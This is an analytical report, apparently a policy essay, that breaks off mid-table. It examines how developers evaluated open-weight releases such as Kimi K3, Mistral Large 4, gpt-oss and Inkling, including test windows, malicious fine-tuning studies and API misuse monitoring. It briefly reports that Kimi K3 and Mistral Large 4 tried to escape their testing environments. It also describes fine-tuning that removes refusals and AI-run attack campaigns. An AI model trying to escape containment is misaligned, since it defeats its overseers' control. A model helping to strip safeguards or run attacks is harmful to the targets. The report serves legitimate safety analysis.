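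In hindsight, the critics have a good case. GPT-2 often lapsed into nonsense after a few paragraphs, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse even though other groups released comparable and larger models while it waited. But the delay may still have been reasonable when OpenAI chose it. It was also limited, since researchers could work with the smaller versions throughout.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, another co-author, looked back at the decision. He compared predicting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. He had become more wary of using imagined future risks to justify policy, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. This is a stronger objection to permanent restrictions than to a delay of a few months, which ends by itself.

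The lack of observed harm is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. OpenAI looked mainly for people who discussed their plans in public. It also found that software couldn't reliably identify GPT-2's text, so a reasonably careful spammer could have used the model unnoticed. The nine months provided some evidence that low-skilled forum users would not quickly turn the published models into working tools for abuse, but very little evidence about what states or organised criminals would do.

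OpenAI had usage data for GPT-3 and found hundreds of actors attempting to misuse it. GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2, so it probably attracted more misuse. But OpenAI could also see far more of what people were doing, and there is no good way to separate the two effects.

In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI nevertheless said it had felt confident publishing GPT-2's full weights because it had not observed significant misuse. The 2019 report had also cited beneficial uses, the partners' research and discussions with other developers. The 2024 comment leaves out most of those reasons and gives too much weight to the lack of misuse seen on forums.

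## How do developers use such windows in 2026?

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, but in 2026 two developers each published a large model's weights within weeks of first serving it through an API. Moonshot AI served Kimi K3 for 11 days in July before publishing its weights, and Mistral served Mistral Large 4 for 23 days in October. Moonshot's window produced a detailed government assessment, but there is little sign that Moonshot itself did safety work during it. Mistral monitored its users and gave selected testers a less restricted version, but outsiders learned little about what it found.

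### Kimi K3: eleven days in July

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, it promised to let everyone download the weights. The Indian Express reports that until 27 July people could use the model only through Moonshot's own service, at $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $15 per million output tokens. Press coverage of the release mentions no programme to monitor misuse. Moonshot may well have kept logs and closed accounts without announcing it, but it isn't known to have made publication depend on what it found in the logs.

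The safety evidence came instead from two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, which published their assessment a week after the launch. They measured how well Kimi K3 could develop exploits, which are working methods of attacking a software flaw. Their test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model scores higher the closer it gets to full control of the target.

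Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in an assessment of cyberattack ability, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment did not name the American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

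Much stronger American models already existed, but the institutes had tested them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful than the stronger models to someone without special access, which would make their existence less reassuring for Moonshot.

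Kimi K3 was also an advance on the open-weight models attackers already had. In the institutes' simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2. The marginal risk of publication therefore looked small compared with the best closed models but larger compared with the best open ones. The comparison with open models seems more relevant to me, because publication would give attackers a model that nobody could monitor or withdraw.

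Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised, along with a 47-page technical report on how it had trained the model and what others would need to run it. It also released some of its software for running the model efficiently (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). A security company's claim that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment reached the press only in August, when Moonshot could no longer withhold the weights (The Straits Times, *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*).

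### Mistral Large 4: two APIs in October

At launch, Mistral said it would publish the weights on 27 October, although some reports said only "by the end of the month". It published them two days late, and there is no sign that a test result caused the delay.

Mistral ran a monitored and filtered public API for Large 4 and a private one for security firms, vetted partners and state authorities, who were to test the model under realistic conditions until the end of the month. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* describes the private version as the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities.

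The private API was the most useful part of the plan for assessing open weights. Its testers worked without most of the provider's filters, and people who download the weights can avoid those filters entirely, so the testers could get a better idea of what publication would make possible. But they were professionals chosen by Mistral, and an ordinary API would not have let them retrain the model as a downloader could. The public API had more varied users but kept its filters on. Neither API could show what a malicious person would do with an unrestricted model.

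Anyone with an account could also measure the preview's abilities. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, gave it 50 on an index of how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists two Chinese open-weight models that did at least as well, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash at 50. This comparison is probably the best public evidence that Mistral's release added little cyber risk, but it isn't conclusive because the index doesn't test a whole attack on a defended network.

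One warning sign was already public on launch day. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and prevented it. Mistral evidently did not see the attempt as a reason to leave the publication date open.

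Mistral acknowledged when it published the weights that the model could make real attacks easier, and said it had adapted its safeguards. The Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral was changing its safeguards in response to data from live monitoring. But the coverage doesn't explain what Mistral saw, how many requests it blocked, or whether any came from serious attackers. The article also reports that Mistral advised organisations hosting the model to add their own safeguards, though an attacker hosting it would have no reason to do so.

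Mistral said the released model refused 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate it had measured for an open-weight model. News.at describes these as requests about cyberattacks, while the Russian article describes the figure as an average over three benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Either way, the model complied with roughly one request in 29, and an attacker can try more than once.

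Mistral also advertised the model's usefulness for security work, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal rate. Mistral Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Mistral contrasted this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral's argument that defending software "often starts with proving that a flaw is real". That is true, but an attacker can make the same request without stating a malicious purpose. A high refusal rate on openly harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to attackers who present their requests as exercises or maintenance.

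### Promising the weights in advance

Both developers promised the weights before they had observed any public use. A window can still be useful after such a promise, because a company can break it if it discovers something bad enough. But the promise makes it harder to act on bad news. Customers may have planned around the release, and a developer that cancels it will have to explain why, perhaps by disclosing a weakness it would rather keep quiet.

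Mistral had a particular reason to keep its word, because it marketed open weights as protection against losing access to a model. The concern was topical. In June 2026 the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model, and Anthropic took the model offline until the order was lifted later that month. Stock told Journal du Net that nobody could cut off access to Mistral's model once copies had spread across the internet. If Mistral had withheld the weights, it would have shown customers that they still depended on a company's decision.

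There is a good argument for promising a date anyway. Without a deadline, a company could keep extending its exclusive access and cite safety as the reason. Outside testers also know how long they have if the date is set. A developer could keep most of these benefits by promising to publish on a certain day unless it found one of several specified problems.

Neither company is known to have done this. ITPro reported that Mistral would release the weights after completing its security tests, which is the closest either came to setting a condition. But a developer can complete a test whatever the result, so the promise could have worked as a stop condition only if it had specified what counted as failing.

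### Publishing a different checkpoint

The published version of Mistral Large 4 had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Mistral said the extra training improved the model's coding, defensive cybersecurity and reasoning efficiency. Mistral also added three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

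After these changes, Mistral's reported score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% for the preview to 41% for the published version, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). Artificial Analysis had independently measured the preview at 27%, which supports the lower figure. Much of an attack on a network also consists of entering commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. So if someone found during the window that the preview kept failing halfway through such an attack, they could not safely assume that the published model would fail too.

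The cyber index rose only from 50 to 51. This suggests that the extra training didn't greatly change how well the model finds and fixes flaws, but it doesn't rule out a larger change in its ability to carry out long attacks. An index can change little even when one skill improves considerably, and the preview's scores on this index's three tests ranged from 16% to 82%.

Testing during the preview may also have made the published model more capable. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing with governments and corporate users helped Mistral improve the model's performance. This is a normal purpose for a preview, but if a developer uses what it learns from testers to strengthen the model, their earlier conclusions about its dangers become less reliable. Mistral could have avoided this by ending training a week or so before publication and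 giving the private testers the final checkpoint. It may have given them later checkpoints, but the public accounts don't establish that.

Moonshot isn't known to have trained Kimi K3 further during its window. If it didn't, the government institutes tested essentially the same model that people later downloaded, apart from any differences in how Moonshot's servers ran it. Their results would then be more direct evidence about the published weights than most of what came from Mistral's longer window.

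| | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Window in 2026 | 16 to 27 July, 11 days | 6 to 29 October, 23 days |
| Promised in advance? | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testers | UK AISI and CAISI | Security firms, vetted partners and state authorities; Artificial Analysis |
| Monitoring announced | None reported | Monitored access, with malicious requests blocked |
| Same checkpoint published? | No change reported | No, three more weeks of training |
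| Published findings | Cyber capabilities and weak safeguards | Benchmark scores and a refusal rate, but no reported misuse figures |
| Publication stopped? | No | No |

### Releases that took other routes

A short window before a promised release is still only one of several practices. Mistral had not used one for its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, which it announced and released under an open licence on the same day (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). For gpt-oss and Inkling, OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied more on laboratory attacks before release than on watching the public use the final model.

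Elon Musk's xAI has waited much longer to publish the weights of its Grok models. It released those of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launch, and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launch. By then xAI had newer models to sell, so it had less to lose by publishing the weights. Such a delay gives a provider more time to observe misuse, and it also lowers the marginal risk of publishing if better open-weight models appear in the meantime.

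But even after a long delay, a developer may publish a version of its model that users haven't tried. The Grok-1 weights came from the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and lacked the later training that had turned the model into a chatbot. xAI therefore published an earlier stage of its model than the one users had tried, while Mistral published a later stage of Mistral Large 4.

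### How far do commercial motives explain the windows?

Kimi K3's window has a fairly simple commercial explanation. For 11 days, everyone who wanted to use a much-discussed model had to go through Moonshot. The model's licence then preserved part of that advantage. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot may also have needed the time to finish its technical report and software. These reasons could explain the delay without a safety purpose, though they do not show that Moonshot ignored safety.

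Mistral's motives were more mixed. Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the model under "Public Preview", with a 50% discount for the first two weeks. Two weeks later, Mistral gave four new audio models the same label, so a preview is an ordinary stage in its product launches. Mistral also planned to compare the new model with its existing ones on real customers before making it the default. The company had gone about five months without a major model, and a preview let it announce this one before training had finished.

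The private API is harder to explain on purely commercial grounds. It took work to set up, and it gave state authorities a chance to find embarrassing problems before publication. Blocking suspicious requests also risks annoying the security researchers Mistral hoped to win as customers. Still, some of the private testing was useful for sales. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, received early access to a specialised version and plans to build services with it. ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité* reports that Orange Cyberdefense's experts will also help Mistral improve the model.

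Safety seems to have influenced what Mistral did during the window more than how long the window lasted. Mistral took precautions, but it arranged them around a release it had already scheduled. A company mainly gathering evidence for a decision would have wanted to finish the model first and observe that version, and would have had little reason to set the date before seeing any results.

Mistral's reply to earlier criticism fits this reading. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on risks from advanced technology, ranked Mistral last of nine AI companies on risk management. Mistral told AFP that the ranking penalised open-weight models, because the companies that deploy them decide how to run them and can build controls suited to their needs (La Gazette France, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). A developer that thinks most of the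 responsibility for safety passes to its users will probably consider misuse seen through its own API less relevant to whether it should publish the weights.

### Did either window change a decision?

Neither window is known to have changed a developer's decision to publish its weights. Moonshot kept to its planned release date after the institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive use. Mistral released its weights two days late, and the released model was more capable than the one it had previewed.

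This could mean that neither company found anything serious enough to stop publication. Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws, and Mistral Large 4 had open-weight competitors with similar cyber scores, so publishing may have been reasonable in both cases. A window can also be useful if it confirms a developer's plans. But a company that would have published whatever it found would have done the same. Without a stop condition, outsiders can't tell whether the findings could have changed the decision. Also, 11 or 23 quiet days are weak evidence about rare attacks.

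The windows did have smaller effects. Mistral changed its safeguards and improved the model, and the assessment of Kimi K3 gave defenders a rough idea of what to expect before the weights were published.

Mistral also developed a variant of Mistral Large 4 for advanced security work, including penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with permission. Le Café du Geek reports that only vetted partners can use it, under contract and on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This restriction shows that Mistral was willing to treat some versions of the model as too risky for general release. But Mistral isn't known to have based that decision on anything it saw during the preview, and the public weights give others a starting point for training a similar variant.

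## What can a developer learn by fine-tuning its own model for harm?

Moonshot's and Mistral's API-only periods could not show what a hostile user would get by retraining the model, because users did not have the weights yet. A developer can find this out by maliciously fine-tuning a copy that it never releases. OpenAI published a detailed study of this kind when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Thinking Machines used a simpler version of the method on its Inkling models in 2026.

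### Why test an altered model?

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm from the rate at which their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates describe the released version, but a determined attacker may use an altered one. A developer should therefore test the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly build from the weights.

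An attacker can alter a model in two ways. Anti-refusal training makes it comply with harmful requests, and capability training makes it better at a dangerous subject. A company that improves a model's grasp of virology for vaccine research, for example, may also unintentionally make it more useful to someone who intends harm.

The result depends on how capable an attacker the testers assume. If they only try a few clever prompts, they will underestimate the danger. But publishing the weights gives little to an attacker who could train an equally good model from scratch. The test is useful when it simulates someone who can retrain a model well but couldn't have built it.

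Even retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, that well-resourced actors account for most of this risk at the frontier. But they note that one altered copy can spread to many users, even if only a handful of groups could do the retraining. They argue that because developers of open-weight models can't rely on controls after release, they should set their capability triggers more cautiously than developers of closed models.

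### Two postponements and no public preview

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model before the end of June 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until later in the summer. He gave no safety reason and said the delay was because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* reported.

On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second postponement, saying OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He didn't know how long this would take. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

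That delay was roughly as long as Mistral's window in 2026, but OpenAI did not let the public use the model through an API, so it relied on laboratory tests instead of observing real use. This avoided exposing anyone to misuse during the delay, but OpenAI also learned nothing about what real users would attempt. It hasn't explained which tests took up the extra weeks, or whether an early result had worried it. Still, the postponement shows that a developer can delay a release for safety reasons days before launch, even under competitive pressure. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips presented the delay as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep pace with Chinese open models.

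### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. That system is probably better than most attackers could obtain. They describe the checkpoint as similar in capability to the published one, so the results apply to the published weights more directly than observations of Mistral's preview do.

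They tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the danger threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The framework calls a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means. In biology, this means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it released in July 2025, as High in biology. It had judged its earlier closed model, o3, below that level.

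The researchers first removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while answering and gave it specialist data. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text.

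OpenAI compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. It did not fine-tune the three open-weight models.

### What the altered model could do

In biology, the altered model knew a lot but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed.

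| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
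| ProtocolQA, on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. After the extra training, the model scored above the expert baseline. Someone who judged it by the released version's score would have concluded that it gave no help.

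TroubleshootingBench gives the best reason to think gpt-oss added to what open models could do. OpenAI created it from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online, so models were less likely to have seen the answers. Both the original and the altered gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, but all the models scored below a strong expert's 36.4%.

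SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. However, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecureBio found the altered model less reliable and thorough than o3 overall. SecureBio also used longer tasks and manual probing, which may explain the difference.

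Extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the altered model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed an attack on any of the networks unaided.

The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Browsing didn't help much either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

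OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. The company also concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

The first conclusion depends largely on the comparison with o3. If o3 is below High and the altered gpt-oss is generally weaker, then it should be below High too. This is reasonable, but any mistake OpenAI made about o3 would also affect the conclusion about gpt-oss. In biology, o3 was already close to the threshold, so even a small mistake could matter.

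The study also tested one of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's early training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. To test the halving, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the halving had no visible effect. Casper and colleagues note that other researchers have substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering, so the details of the method may matter. By attacking its own model, a developer can at least discover that such a defence isn't working before relying on it.

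### What METR could check

A low score can mean that a model is fairly safe or that the testers were bad at making it dangerous. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to examine its method. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the altered model. But the preliminary results and transcripts came from an attack on o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR could judge whether the method was sensible, and it later read the published gpt-oss results. It did not evaluate the model as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

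OpenAI also limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days, using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight and listed one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR reports that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so whether a later model counted as High might depend on this one. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and to train the altered model on material more like the test. OpenAI did both. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so the company corrected it and retested all the models.

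SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, also reviewed the method. According to Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It declined three that reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, reviewers wanted to know how much an open model could add by answering requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered most of its test questions, so the comparison would reveal little. That is true of the test questions, which are mostly harmless. But people planning an attack will sometimes need to ask for things that closed models refuse, and an open model may be most useful to them then.

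The most serious remaining doubt was about the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI may well have set a proper stop condition in advance, but outsiders can't confirm that it did, or that gpt-oss was comfortably below it.

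METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, METR edited its discussion of the thresholds to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

### A simpler test for Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026, the day it launched the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was also previewing a smaller version, Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing. The company published those weights on 30 July.

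Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It reported that the variants provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This fine-tuning resembles the first step of OpenAI's attack. Thinking Machines does not describe a second step of training the variants in biology or hacking, so its results are weaker evidence of what a skilled and patient attacker could achieve.

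The outside testing covered more subjects than OpenAI's. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, while Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. None of them found that Inkling would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models, and those that assessed safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. However, most of the outside evidence on catastrophic misuse came from FAR.AI.

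Thinking Machines published few numbers that would help others check its conclusion. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for the altered variants. It reports that the released model scored 78% on FORTRESS, a test with adversarial prompts, while five other open-weight models scored between 36% and 77.6%. But these scores mostly measure safeguards that an attacker would remove.

The card's ordinary benchmarks are more useful here. Inkling scored 64% on a test of command-line work, while GLM-5.2, which was already available to download, scored 83%. Attackers who wanted a model to run commands for them already had a stronger option. This makes the company's conclusion about cyber risk fairly believable, though a command-line score is only indirect evidence about hacking and almost no evidence about biology.

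### Could a real attacker do better?

OpenAI spent a limited time fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm, but attackers can keep working on the published weights for years. Some may also have better data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. An intelligence agency might have a private collection of such flaws.

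One reply is that OpenAI seemed to have few easy ways left to strengthen its attack. Its researchers tried several other ways to improve the cyber results, including training on another model's successful attempts, and none added more than four percentage points. The best-resourced attackers also have less need for gpt-oss, since they may be able to build or steal a better model. This reply is fairly convincing for cybersecurity but weaker for biology, where further training raised scores substantially and someone could add more specialist knowledge than OpenAI did.

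METR gives the example of a biology start-up that could retrain the model on a large scale for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Criminals could benefit from this work without paying for it or having the skill to do it themselves. OpenAI's results don't rule this out, because the start-up could have more resources than the attacker imagined in OpenAI's study.

An attacker can also make more attempts. OpenAI estimated that the altered model would need about 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of open-source code for flaws, but probably not when breaking into a live company network, where failures might alert the defenders.

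Better tools could make the model more capable after release than it was in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran the model with fairly simple software, and other researchers have obtained better results with systems that keep track of a long task and delegate parts of it. Gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly, so such a system might help it considerably. An attacker could also train gpt-oss on the output of a stronger model. Legitimate developers already do something similar. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training Inkling.

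But by the time much better tools exist, attackers will usually have better open-weight models to use with them. Within a year of the gpt-oss study, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An attacker in 2026 would have little reason to spend months improving gpt-oss. Later tools therefore cast more doubt on OpenAI's claim about the most an attacker could ever get from gpt-oss than on its decision to publish the model.

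### Do the tests resemble real attacks?

Most of the biology tests use harmless questions that stand in for steps in making a weapon. A model that passes them all could still fail to help a novice who contaminates a sample or misreads an instruction, and a model that fails some could still help a novice who gets past those steps another way.

Failing a test is generally more informative than passing it. Wallace and colleagues argue that poor performance on the cyber tests strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself. The total failure on the simulated networks is good evidence of this, but weaker evidence about whether the model could help a skilled hacker with one part of an attack.

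The biological results were mixed, which makes them harder to interpret. The altered model beat experts at answering written questions but not at finding errors in lab procedures. OpenAI concluded that the model would not give novices meaningful help, which assumes that practical troubleshooting is a serious obstacle for them. That assumption is plausible, but none of these tests involved a novice using the model in a laboratory.

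Tests of the model alone can also miss harm that it helps attackers do through other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers would otherwise limit and monitor such attempts. A developer that offers both kinds, as OpenAI does, has extra reason to check for this.

### How small steps add up

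Both companies relied partly on comparisons with models that were already public. OpenAI first compared its altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered model generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer stood out much in biology. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss had fallen because other developers had published first.

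The comparison also made the rival models look safer, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned them. If a rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without fine-tuning, it would probably do at least as well with it, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. Where gpt-oss did better, it is less clear how much of the lead came from the model and how much from the extra training.

The main difficulty is that small increases in risk can add up when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the test can't reliably detect differences that small. Ten developers in a row could each conclude that they had added no material risk, although the tenth model would score 30 points above the starting point. OpenAI's tests have this problem to some extent, because some of their margins of error were several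 points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Risk can also rise without an increase in capability. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips, whereas Inkling-Small can run on one. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) includes Inkling, then two weeks old, among the open-weight models used for comparison. Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on several coding and reasoning tests but recalled far fewer facts. A company can compare the two models' abilities, find little difference, and overlook how many more people can afford to run the smaller one. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility, and that finding no advance in dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It doesn't say how much easier access would have to become before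 it withheld a model.

Defenders of the marginal test can reply that if an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding a second one may protect nobody, while people lose its benefits. This is right for a single developer that takes existing models as given. It is less convincing for developers as a group, because each one helps to create the baseline that the next will use, and the least cautious can move it for everyone else. Paskov and colleagues found that most recent open-weight releases met none of their standards for evaluation, so a careful developer may be comparing its model with ones that hardly anyone tested.

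OpenAI's two-part conclusion has the advantage of including an absolute limit, which would stop the gradual increase. Even if gpt-oss had been no more dangerous than Kimi K2, a finding of High would have counted against publication. But the limit has to stay in place as models improve, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it does while the thresholds are secret. Developers could also compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, which would show the accumulated change.

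Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace. Once one does, the next model of equal ability will exceed the absolute limit but add little marginal risk. The researchers recommend considering both the absolute limit and marginal risk, but do not say which should decide when they conflict.

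## How well does misuse seen through an API predict misuse of open weights?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines attacked their own models to find out what an altered copy could do, but no real attackers took part. Evidence of what people try to do comes mainly from companies that serve models through an API and keep records of their use. Anthropic, whose models remain closed, has published detailed accounts of misuse. Using such records to predict what would happen after a model's weights are published requires considering who and what they leave out.

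### How a provider finds misuse

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that reads requests and answers and estimates whether they belong to a prohibited category. It can block an exchange immediately and flag the account for staff to examine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

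Staff reviewed the request and noticed that the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic then opened an investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application. Investigators look beyond the text at things like email addresses, network connections and links to accounts that the company has already banned. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and hid their location by sending their traffic through the US.

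Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and warned governments and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days. Before a model's weights are published, a ban may therefore interrupt a determined user only briefly, though the provider can use what it learned to look for that user again.

Other investigations begin with a search, as when Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Picking out the worrying ones probably required people who understood both the biology and the institutions, and a small developer may not have such people.

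The company may then publish some of its cases. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its 2026 report, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

### What Anthropic found in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described large-scale extortion using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also covered a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI.

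In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this method. The espionage case has therefore become more relevant to open weights, since an attacker who downloads a capable model would no longer have to invent the system that directs it.

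The later cases included a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. Microsoft independently reported one of the group's methods, infecting guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Defenders can still find that kind of evidence when an attacker uses open weights, because it comes from the victims' side, but they would not have the record of how the group planned its attacks and what it asked the model to do.

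Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. We can't tell how many attackers were behind them, since one attacker may use thousands of accounts and many people may share a single account.

Anthropic rarely reports the time between the first misuse and its detection, but some of the 2026 cases show how long the activity lasted.

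| User | Activity | Duration |
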